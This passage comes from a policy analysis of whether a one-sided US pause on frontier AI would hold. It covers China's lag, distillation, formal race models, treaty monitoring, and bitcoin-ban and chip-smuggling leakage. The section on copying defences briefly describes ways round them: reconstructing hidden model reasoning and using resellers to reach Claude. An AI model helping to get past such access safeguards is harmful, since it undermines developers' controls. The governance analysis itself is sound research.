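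The second step assumes that compute is the only important difference between the two countries. The fourth step involves the most judgement, and IFP calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's distillation experiments. In one of these, described by the Hindustan Times, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The effect is large, but it comes from a small model learning from its own company's larger one, so converting it into months for a developer near the frontier is mostly guesswork. Saif Khan told the newspaper that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has written on pacing for IFP, so his estimate is not independent confirmation.

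The numbers also add up a little too neatly. If distillation explains the whole difference between 13 months and 6.5, then theft, hiring, published research and Chinese inventions contribute nothing, when each presumably contributes something. Either IFP overestimates the effect of distillation, or the American advantage in compute is worth more than 13 months.

ChinaTalk prefers the second answer. It uses the cycling term "drafting" for everything a follower gains by staying close behind a leader. Besides distillation, Chinese developers can use methods American companies have already proved, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following shortens China's lag by more than 6.5 months. But it estimates that the lag without drafting would be only 13 to 14 months, so its figures allow for little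 gain from these other channels.

#### Objections to the estimate

Chinese developers' skill at doing more with less may explain some of the missing months, but there is good reason to doubt that it explains most of them. They have made real advances in efficiency, including a DeepSeek method called multi-head latent attention, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits China with leading the world in research on efficient models. But an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than it helps those with a lot, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out. American companies can copy published Chinese methods and run them on more chips. ChinaTalk adds that companies with more compute can also run more experiments, so they should usually find more improvements.

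*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a writer at the AI company Zyphra, which the writer says also distils, raises another objection. It argues that distilled data mainly gives a model a cheap start. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training rewards its successes. It adds that if distillation became impossible, Chinese experts could write similar starting data at greater cost. But CNAS (2026), a report from another Washington think tank, argues that a better start also improves the later stage, because a stronger model can solve more of the problems and so learns from harder ones. If so, cutting off distillation would set Chinese developers back by more than the cost of replacing the data.

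Dependence on distillation also varies between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that China's large technology companies have plenty of their own data and need distillation much less than independent developers do. It cited as evidence that Anthropic had not caught any of them, but Anthropic has since attributed 151 million exchanges with its models to Alibaba. Heavy use of distillation doesn't prove that Alibaba needs it. ByteDance has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, and according to Chinese media its founder said that copying could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead.

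So American work probably saves Chinese developers several months, but the 6.5-month figure is much less certain than the measured lag.

### How long China would take to catch up

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Epoch AI's seven months is a gap of this kind. The forward-looking gap is the catch-up time, and estimating it requires a forecast.

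The AI Futures Project's forecast of about a year starts from a lead of four to eight months and adds time because Chinese developers could no longer learn from new American models and algorithms. The group gives no calculation, but the forecast can be roughly checked against IFP's figures. Based on those, Chinese developers would reach today's American level in about 6.5 months if they kept every benefit of following, or about 13 months if they lost all of it at once and had only their own compute.

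After a halt, existing American models would stay in use, so Chinese developers could keep distilling from them and would lose most of the advantage only as they caught up. That suggests they would catch up in less than a year. But unreleased American models might be two months further ahead, and the 13-month estimate assumes that Chinese developers would have methods as good as the American ones. About a year is a reasonable guess, though anything from seven to 15 months would fit the same evidence.

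This gives a value for *d*, the slowdown among developers outside the pause. If Chinese developers take 12 months to make progress that now takes them 6.5, their pace falls by about 46 per cent. If the US also does 72 per cent of the world's frontier development, in line with its share of compute, and a quarter of that leaks, a US-only pause cuts the worldwide pace to about a third of its current level. An EU-only pause leaves the pace at 95 per cent or more even if nothing leaks, because few developers elsewhere depend on European models.

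The compute ratio could change during the pause. American companies currently can't get enough chips to meet demand, so a chip that China doesn't get usually goes to an American customer. If paused companies needed fewer chips, Chinese developers might find it easier to rent them abroad, unless export controls prevented it. China can't easily replace the chips it can't get abroad with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

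American officials may also disagree about how much lead is enough. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that people in Washington said a larger lead would make them more comfortable with a slowdown, but none could clearly say how large. Qian argues that fear of China determines the answer more than test results do. If so, better measurements of the lead might not make a US pause much more likely. They would still be needed to decide when to end one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how to measure the American lead among its open research questions.

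### Two ways of slowing down without stopping

ChinaTalk's main conclusion is that the US could slow down by itself and probably stay ahead. This conclusion applies to two policies, both milder than a pause.

One policy restricts what developers can use, such as the compute they spend on new models or the AI they use to automate research. Chinese developers would catch up somewhat, but less than the size of the cut suggests, because each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute. The table gives a rough estimate, based on IFP's figures, of the long-run lead in months if Chinese compute stays the same. The last two columns are based on different assumptions about how much Chinese developers gain from following.

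| US compute for development | Lead without any copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers up to 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |
| A tenth | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |

The lead would shrink gradually, so a short restriction would reduce it by less than this. Halving the compute would still leave a lead on either assumption, which supports ChinaTalk's conclusion. But the AI Futures Project's proposed minimums for customer service and safety research would leave only 5 per cent of compute for improving capabilities. If companies now use half of their compute for development, this would cut development compute to a tenth of its current level, and most of the lead would eventually disappear.

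The other policy lets companies keep building but requires them to hold new models longer for safety tests before release. Suppose following American work saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay every release by an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between the two countries' public models may hardly change, and the gap between their best models, including unreleased ones, should stay the same or grow.

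Delaying a model's public release protects the American lead well because it doesn't slow development. The delay gives testers more time before release, which helps against misuse. It does much less to reduce the risk that developers lose control of a model before it is released, or that companies use unreleased models to build even more powerful ones.

An outright pause would shrink the US lead more than either policy, because American capabilities would stop improving while Chinese ones kept rising. ChinaTalk's argument that China would slow down too still applies, but its conclusion that the US would probably stay ahead holds only if the pause ends before China catches up. IFP's own experts are more cautious even about slowing down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits would outweigh the harms, and recommend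 extending the lead over China to gain more time.

### If copying gets harder

American developers have started cutting off distillation even though no pause is in place. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting outputs for training. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are getting 90 to 99 per cent less data, and the Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost the company 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Both companies are assessing their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

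There are some signs of an effect in China. The developer Z.AI (Zhipu) missed its November 2026 release date for GLM-5.5, partly because of the new safeguards, according to an unnamed source cited in The Business Times. New American limits on renting chips abroad could cause further delays, which will make it hard to tell the two causes apart. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the safeguards to affect smaller updates first, and the limits on computing power to matter more for the next generation of models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

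This weakens one of the arguments for a US pause. If Chinese developers can no longer learn much from American models, stopping work on new ones won't slow them much. But the same defences should increase the American lead. In the extreme case, where copying stops completely and IFP's figures are right, the lead would grow from 6.5 months to about 13. Chinese developers would then have twice as far to go after a halt, but the halt wouldn't deprive them of any help, so catching up would still take them around a year.

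Stronger defences might also make Chinese developers less dependent in the long run, by forcing them to build the research capacity that copying has let them do without. ByteDance's ban suggests that at least one company wants to build that capacity anyway.

For now, some copying of American models seems hard to prevent. Chinese users can buy access to Claude from resellers who route their requests through other countries, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers see the code a model writes and most of the steps that produced it, and can check the result by running tests. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese developers have gained the most from American models in coding, which is also the skill that matters most for hacking and for automating AI research. A pause that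 kept existing models in service would still let Chinese developers learn from them.

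## Formal models of a leader that slows while a rival does not

The slowdown among developers outside a pause, *d*, can't really be constant, because a follower has less left to copy each month after the leader stops. So far it has been a single number, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) makes it depend on the size of the gap between leader and follower. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, a leader and a follower, during a future period of very fast progress. A capability score of 0 means AI that fully automates coding, and 1 means AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months and covers the upper half of the scale in the last three.

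### How a follower closes on a halted leader

Each month the follower's capability rises by

*a* × exp(*γt*) × *φ*(*B*)/*φ*(0) + *δ* × (*F* − *B*).

Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research, and the rest is diffusion from the leader.

- *F* is the leader's capability and *B* the follower's, so *F* − *B* is the gap. Diffusion stops if the follower gets ahead.
- *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month, about 0.106.
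- *a* is how fast the follower's own research would go at the start if its models already scored 0, about 0.0016 a month.
- exp(*γt*) is the growth in research capacity after *t* months. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so capacity doubles every year (*γ* is about 0.058).
- *φ*(*B*)/*φ*(0) is how much the follower's models speed up its research, compared with models that score 0. Models that score 1 make research ten times as fast.

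The follower starts six months behind, with a score of −0.0585 when the leader is at 0. Diffusion therefore adds 0.0585 × 0.106, or about 0.0062 a month. At that score, *φ*(*B*)/*φ*(0) is 0.87, so the follower's own research adds 0.0016 × 0.87, or about 0.0014 a month. Diffusion supplies about 81 per cent of the total monthly gain of 0.0076.

At that speed the follower would close the gap in under eight months. It can't keep up that speed against a halted leader, because diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it slows as the gap shrinks. Diffusion alone would still leave 28 per cent of the gap after 12 months and would never fully close it, so the follower's own research has to close the rest. If that research stayed at its starting speed, catching up would take almost 16 months, but more chips and better models speed it up and cut the time to 12 months.

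Solving the equation month by month shows that the follower slows gradually after the leader halts. Its speed is unchanged at first, but after six months it has fallen to about 60 per cent of its starting level, and the follower has closed about 61 per cent of the gap. The average slowdown over the six months is 22 per cent, whereas the rough calculation in the previous section assumed 46 per cent throughout. A short pause by the leader therefore slows the follower less than that calculation suggested.

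#### Where the 81 per cent comes from

Gan chose *a* and *δ* to reproduce the AI Futures Project's estimates of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, and didn't measure how much the follower depends on diffusion. So the model shows what else has to be true if catching up takes a year, but it can't confirm that it does.

The result is very sensitive to those two inputs. If own research has a constant speed, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, the catch-up time divided by the original lead is

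(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

If the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, *u* is about 3.9 and diffusion supplies 80 per cent of progress. But the evidence in the previous section is consistent with a lag of about 6.5 months and a catch-up time of anywhere from seven to 15 months, so the share from diffusion could be as low as 14 per cent or as high as 86 per cent.

A comparison with actual chip numbers suggests that Gan's follower is too weak to represent China. Gan calculates that the follower's research equals what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce, a ratio of nearly 60 to 1. The Institute for Progress put the American advantage at about 16 to 1, and the countries' total shares of compute are closer to 7 to 1. At 16 to 1, the follower's own research would run at a quarter of the leader's speed. In a similar case that Gan reports, with the same six-month lag, catching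 up takes 9.1 months. At 7 to 1, it would take about eight months. The figure would move back towards 12 months if Chinese developers used their chips much less productively than American developers do, but there was little sign of that in the previous section.

### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down without stopping doesn't necessarily lose its lead. The gap settles at the size where the follower's own research plus what it gains through diffusion equals the leader's progress. If the follower's own research is faster than the leader's progress, the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader reaches the end of the scale first. Otherwise, the follower never overtakes.

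In Gan's scenario, the leader needs to spend only about 0.86 per cent of its compute on research to stay ahead. At equal capability, it must spend at least as much compute on research as the follower, which runs at full speed and devotes half its compute to research. If the leader spends only 0.5 per cent of its compute on research and a quarter on safety, the follower passes it after about 20 months.

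The minimum rises in proportion to the follower's compute. If the follower also spends half its compute on research, the minimum is about 3 per cent when the leader has 16 times as much compute and 7 per cent when it has 7 times as much. The AI Futures Project's proposed rules would leave 5 per cent for improving capabilities, which is between those figures. Whether those rules would preserve the American lead indefinitely therefore depends on which measure of Chinese compute is more accurate.

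A leader that stays ahead can also lose much of its time to respond. In Gan's model, a leader that puts 5 per cent of compute into research stays in front throughout, but the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months to a low of 4.5. A government that relied on restarting when a rival came close would have much less warning than at the beginning.

Losing the lead for a while may matter less than American officials fear. Gan models a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower advances. The follower overtakes it, but the leader restarts with a much larger stock of chips and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. This result assumes that the paused country keeps installing chips at the old rate and that the follower gains no decisive military or other advantage while it is ahead.

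### Rules that protect one country and endanger the rest

In Gan's model, a catastrophe is a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, and the risk comes from two sources. State hazard is the monthly risk from having a model of a given capability in use. Step hazard is the risk from training a more capable model, and it depends on how much capability rises, not how fast. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both.

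If we ignore the follower, the leader's full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk, which is again the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure. Gan puts three-quarters of the hazard in the upper half of the capability scale. The follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed, so after 18 months its models would be about 2.2 times as dangerous as equally capable models in the leading country. Gan assumed this ratio, which is the model's version of *k*, the relative danger of work done abroad.

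The table gives the risk of catastrophe, in per cent, when the follower races throughout. The middle columns split the worldwide risk between the two countries, with some rounding. The last column shows the results without an assumption explained below.

| Rule for the leader | Worldwide risk | From the leader | From the follower | Worldwide risk if the first arrival doesn't end the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
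| None (full-speed race) | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| 12-month pause, freed compute to safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41 | 11 | 31 | 86 |
| Only older models may do AI research | 87 | 51 | 36 | 97 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |

A risk ceiling makes the leader slow down whenever its danger reaches a monthly limit, and moves the freed compute into safety research. A limit on research models lets companies use only models from several months earlier to develop new ones. If we ignore the follower, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75 per cent to 65, and the limit on research models lowers it to 68. When the follower is racing, the ceiling raises the worldwide risk from 80 per cent to 97, and the limit on research models raises it to 87.

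This happens because both rules slow the leader mainly near the top of the scale, a stretch it would otherwise cross in a few months. The follower then has time to almost catch up, and the world spends longer with two highly capable systems in use, one of them under much weaker safety practices. Compute minimums spread the delay over the whole period, so more of it comes while both countries' models are less dangerous. With an early pause, all of the delay comes at that stage.

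This is a backfire in the full sense, and it happened without leakage. No company moved abroad, and the worldwide pace of development fell. These rules would have counted as improvements in the opening section's arithmetic because it adds up development work and leaves out how long dangerous systems stay in use.

#### Two assumptions behind the ranking

Gan's main results assume that the danger ends for everyone when the first country reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because its AI can then protect the world. Any delay near the top then prolongs the danger from the follower. If the follower instead remains dangerous until it also reaches the top, the risk ceiling makes no difference (99 per cent with or without it) and the limit on research models helps slightly. So the finding that these rules backfire depends on the leader's AI being able to make the follower's safe. The argument that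 large AI systems will police small ones rests on a similar hope.

The other assumption is about when safety research is most useful. The AI Futures Project expects it to be more useful later and would rather slow down then. It considers a well-run risk ceiling the best rule, and criticises fixed compute shares because most of the extra time they provide comes at low capability. Gan's main calibration assumes that a month of safety research with the same share of compute is equally useful at every capability level. This removes one of the main reasons to slow down later, which makes the model favour early delay more than the group does. The group sees more value in early delay if rivals can easily steal or distil models.

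The best date to start a one-sided pause also depends on the speed of progress. With Gan's 18-month full-speed period, the best pause starts at once and leaves a worldwide risk of 29 per cent. When Gan doubles the period to 36 months, the best pause starts almost 15 months in and leaves a risk of 49 per cent.

#### What a year alone can buy

Two 12-month pauses in the table leave very different risks, mainly because only one puts the freed compute into safety research. In Gan's formula, a year with that compute in safety research cuts the hazard of every later model by about 89 per cent. A year with no compute for safety research still cuts it by about 40 per cent, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no compute. Nobody has measured either effect. Gan chose the value of safety research so that a 12-month delay with normal safety work would lower the leader's risk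 from 75 to 40 per cent, a reduction the AI Futures Project had suggested for a different policy.

If those assumptions hold, the rival's participation lowers the risk only slightly during the first year. A joint 12-month pause leaves a worldwide risk of 27 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the one-sided pause. The main advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer, which reduces the risk to 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. In the model, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months restarts just as the follower catches up, so a longer one-sided pause would give up the lead.

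Better security would extend that limit. If it halved the rate of diffusion, the leader could pause for about 15 months, and using the extra time would reduce the risk from 29 to 18 per cent. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, which might represent chip export controls, would allow a pause of 13.5 months and leave the risk at 24 per cent.

Nora Belrose worries about a sudden jump when development restarts after such a pause. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how a regulator could prevent one. Compute quadruples in a year, so a company that restarts a year late can follow its original schedule by using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. The rest can go to safety or customers. This keeps the extra compute from speeding up development, provided the regulator can enforce the smaller share just when competition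 with the follower is closest.

The same paper models the rival only as a 12-month limit on delay, and examines whether a company can stay within that limit while keeping its monthly risk under a ceiling. The company can do so only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as in the scenario, and even that may not be enough. A government that commits to a one-year pause is therefore relying on safety research being productive enough, without knowing how productive it is.

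### Growing compute during a pause

An agreement for both countries to stop also has a weakness, because the longer the follower waits before secretly breaking it, the faster it can catch up. The capability gap stays the same while both are stopped, but the follower gains more chips, which speed up its own research. Gan calculates that the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 months if it waited two.

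The leader thus has less and less time to notice and respond, and needs more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, successful cheating is worth 3.2 to a country, cooperation 2.5 and an open race 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of detection in time is then just enough to make cheating unattractive, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Keeping detection at that level costs more as the time to respond shrinks, and after 18.9 months it costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Gan made up the values, so the exact months mean little. The growing need for monitoring is a more reliable result, as long as paused countries keep adding chips.

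This matters for supporters who see a partial pause as a first step towards a treaty. In the model, the treaty works better when the leader has a large lead, because a cheating follower then needs longer to catch up. A one-sided pause uses up that lead. Gan finds that a follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of an agreement, which is too short a time for cooperation to last at the assumed cost of monitoring. If the US paused alone for most of a year before reaching an agreement with China, it might have too little of its lead left to make the agreement safe. Negotiating during the first months of the pause, or also agreeing to limit new chips, would reduce the problem.

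### Older models of technology races

In Gan's model, equations determine how much research and safety work the follower does, so the follower can't choose to become more reckless or more careful when the leader slows. Older models of technology races are simpler and leave out calendar time and diffusion, but they let rivals choose how careful to be.

#### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave each team a level of capability and let it choose a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that team.

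When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, the strength of the rivalry. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.6, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team can then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2. Winning that way is worth less than 0.2 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by overtaking. In this model, the lead limits how cautious the leader can be without being overtaken, and a smaller lead or a more bitter rivalry lowers that limit.

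Armstrong and colleagues let the teams settle on their safety levels together, but a pause is closer to a law that fixes the leader's level in advance. Under their model's rules, if the law sets the leader's safety at 0.6, the second team wins by going just below 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to 70. If the law requires complete safety, the second team can win at just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to 30 per cent. The rival hurries when the leader is only partly restrained, but can take its time when the leader has visibly withdrawn. This depends on the rival believing that the leader has withdrawn, fearing disaster as much as the leader does and being equally good at preventing it. Still, a race model doesn't necessarily support the critics of a one-sided pause.

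Having fewer teams also lowers the risk in most versions of the model. For example, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with three teams and 50 per cent with two when capability ranges from 0 to 1, *e* is 1 and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A pause that removed a team at random would lower the risk, but a US-only pause would remove the leading teams. If the next two were close in capability, they might compete more dangerously than the leader had competed with either of them.

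#### Emery-Xu, Park and Trager

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race. Two states choose their safety levels as before, but the one with the higher score is now more likely, not certain, to win. The size of its advantage depends on what they call decisiveness. For instance, a state that leads by 0.1 in score wins 62 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 5 and 88 per cent at 20.

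More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When luck matters more, a state that slows down loses less, and its rival gains less by cutting safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody is sure which research will work. They point out that American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in the early stages of work on the bomb. This is a reason, separate from Gan's, to think that a state loses less by slowing down alone early in a race than late.

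States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but both may cut safety sharply when they learn that they are close. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than secrecy up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. A well-monitored US pause would make American capabilities public, which might calm China while the gap is wide but could encourage racing as it closes.

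A government that plans to restart when a rival gets close will restart too early if secrecy leads it to overestimate the rival's progress. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the US built up its own quickly. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the US had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful. This weakens the case for restraint by one side, much like Gan's assumption that the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes.

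*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, and it points to another drawback of letting a rival catch up. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. A pause that closed the gap could therefore end the laggard's restraint. It's unclear whether the total danger would rise, since the paused leader also takes fewer risks in the meantime.

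### Europe, third countries and small hardware

These models were designed for races between leading powers, so they apply most directly to a US-only pause. In Gan's equation, know-how flows only from the leader to the follower, so a pause by a bloc further behind, such as the EU, would change nothing for the leader or the follower. A joint US-EU pause would therefore have almost the same effect as a US-only one. In all of the models, companies can't relocate and chip supplies don't respond to the pause, so the models can't show whether development would move elsewhere.

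None of these models includes small hardware either. Compute in Gan's model grows because countries install more chips, so someone with a fixed number of chips gets none of that growth. The models also have only two countries or a handful of teams, while a model of small hardware would need many private groups that no government can bargain with.

The last column of the table, where one country's success doesn't protect anyone from the other's AI, comes closest to a world in which dangerous AI can run on small hardware. There the leader's pause reduces the worldwide risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. But if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress in safety, Gan's figure for the risk after the same pause falls to 47 per cent. If the leader can't control everyone else's AI, most of the benefit of a pause would come from safety methods that developers elsewhere are able and willing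 to use.

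## What moved when other activities were banned in one place

The formal models don't include leakage, and nobody has measured it directly, because no government has banned frontier AI development. But some governments have restricted bitcoin mining, chip exports, stem-cell research or skilled immigration while others didn't, and researchers have tracked what happened next. The mining ban and the export controls help show how easily hardware moves, while the limits on stem-cell funding and visas are better evidence of how easily researchers move.

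### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised processors that compete, by making repeated guesses, to add blocks of transactions to the currency's public ledger. The winner of each round receives new coins and fees. The miners' computing power, called hashrate, is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. In May 2021, when China had about 44 per cent of the world's hashrate, its government announced a ban on mining.

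The main data come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. Miners combine their computing power in pools and share the rewards, and several large pools tell the centre where their members connect from. According to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), the world's hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) reproduces China's monthly shares of the hashrate. With the dates moved one month later to match the centre's, China's share was 43.98 per cent in May, 34.25 in June, zero in July and August, and 22.29 in September.

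Some machines went abroad quickly. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing into Kazakhstan, where established mining companies received many calls from owners looking for space. Other machines went to the US, Canada and South America. Rauchs reported that between April and August the American share of hashrate rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent and Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent.

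Those increases overstate how much mining moved, because every other country's share rises automatically when China's drops to zero. But total mining also recovered. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows that the world's hashrate had almost returned to its pre-ban level by 21 December, less than six months after its low point, and reached a record high in February 2022.

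#### What stayed in China

By January 2022 China had recovered to 21.11 per cent of the world's hashrate, second only to the US. The centre doubts that miners could have set up so many hidden sites in the month between August and September. It thinks many had carried on in secret, using foreign internet addresses until they felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

The August figures show some sign of this. Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 9 per cent of the world's mining, or about 11 EH/s, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country. Even if all of that mining was really in China, it would explain only a little over a third of the 30 EH/s that reappeared there in September.

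Most miners seem to have stopped at first. A false address hides a machine's location, but it doesn't reduce the world's total hashrate. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* uses the fall in that total to estimate that the ban affected about 51 per cent of bitcoin mining, more than China's recorded share. Compliance was therefore probably close to complete for a few weeks, after which many miners quietly started again.

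China's share of mining fell from 44 per cent before the ban to about 21 per cent once the world total had recovered. Other countries had therefore replaced about 23 of China's 44 percentage points, which puts leakage at roughly a little over half. The remaining 21 points were mining that continued secretly in China. Miners abroad would have bought some new machines anyway, so the ban itself probably caused less leakage than this. Still, a strong government had banned an activity that uses a great deal of electricity, and within about six months the ban was having almost no effect on the world total.

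Enforcement has reduced China's hidden mining slowly. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), an industry estimate, put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1 per cent in late 2025. Police raids in the Xinjiang region that December preceded a fall of only about 5 EH/s, from 125 to 120, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimated that China still had 12.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, more than any country except the US and Russia.

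Philpot also reports a different kind of exception in Venezuela, where hashrate rose by about a fifth in one quarter of 2026 despite a total ban on mining. This is probably because the state runs most of the country's mining and exempts itself. A government could likewise stop its companies from developing frontier AI and continue the work in its own laboratories.

#### Why mining came back

*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) explains why a ban in one country hardly affects the total amount of mining. The network pays out the same number of coins however many miners compete for them. In a simplified version of the paper's argument, the payout is worth *R*, a unit of hashrate (computing power) costs *c* to run, and miners keep joining until total hashrate reaches *R*/*c*. A national ban doesn't change *R*, so the remaining miners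 each earn more, and others join until the total is back at *R*/*c*. The total stays lower only if costs rise. For example, if mining is 10 per cent more expensive in the remaining countries, the total settles about 9 per cent lower.

Miners can also move easily. They can ship their equipment in containers, need few staff and can operate without a grid connection. They replace their processors every two to five years anyway, so they can send the next batch somewhere else.

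Frontier AI has no fixed payout of this kind. A paused company's customers could keep using its existing models, so their spending wouldn't automatically go to a developer abroad. But that developer would have a better chance of building the world's best model, and investors or governments might pay a lot for that chance.

Mining bans also show how leakage can make a ban backfire, in this case by raising carbon emissions. Since nearly all the banned mining is replaced, worldwide emissions rise if the replacement uses even slightly dirtier electricity. Ibañez and colleagues calculate that a ban in a country with clean electricity can increase worldwide emissions. They also cite a forecast by Sang and colleagues, made before China's ban, in which the effect depended on where the miners went. Emissions would fall by 0.2 per cent if miners spread out in proportion to existing mining, but rise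 by 4.4 per cent if they moved to the most profitable places. For AI, the corresponding quantity is *k*, the relative danger of work done abroad. Unlike the carbon content of electricity, *k* has no published tables.

Cheap energy close to China wasn't enough to keep Bitcoin miners in a country. In the nine months after China's ban, Kazakhstan's electricity use rose by 7.4 per cent and the country had repeated power cuts. The government then raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered sites, and by January 2022 Kazakhstan's share of global Bitcoin mining had fallen to 13.2 per cent. Russia borders China and has large energy reserves, but its hashrate fell from 13.56 to 8.74 EH/s between August 2021 and January 2022. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests political risk kept miners away.

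### Keeping chips from leaving

Chinese miners could take their machines with them. A government that paused frontier AI could try to keep AI chips from moving abroad by banning their export, and American controls on exports to China are the best available test of how well that works. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) dates the first controls on chipmaking equipment to 2019 and those on AI chips to 2022. The US government tightened the controls in each of the next three years.

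Chinese companies can get round the controls by smuggling chips, buying chips too weak to fall under the rules, or renting computing power through the cloud, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). In one case, a network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, so this case, though large and successfully prosecuted, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the total.

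The leakage rate implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. One assumption is that they would have owned a quarter of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents, or 3.75 million. They owned about 0.8 million, excluding smuggled chips, so on that assumption the controls held back about 3 million. Smuggling replaced 22 per cent of those, or 10 or 54 per cent with Epoch AI's low and high estimates. If Chinese companies would have owned only 15 per cent of the world's chips, the central figure rises to 46 per cent. Chips rented abroad would add to the leakage, because Chinese developers can use them without importing them.

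That range is wide, but even its upper end is well short of complete leakage after three years of controls. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had some reason to exaggerate, since complaining about the controls might help loosen them. But the large American lead in computing capacity also suggests that the controls have had a real effect.

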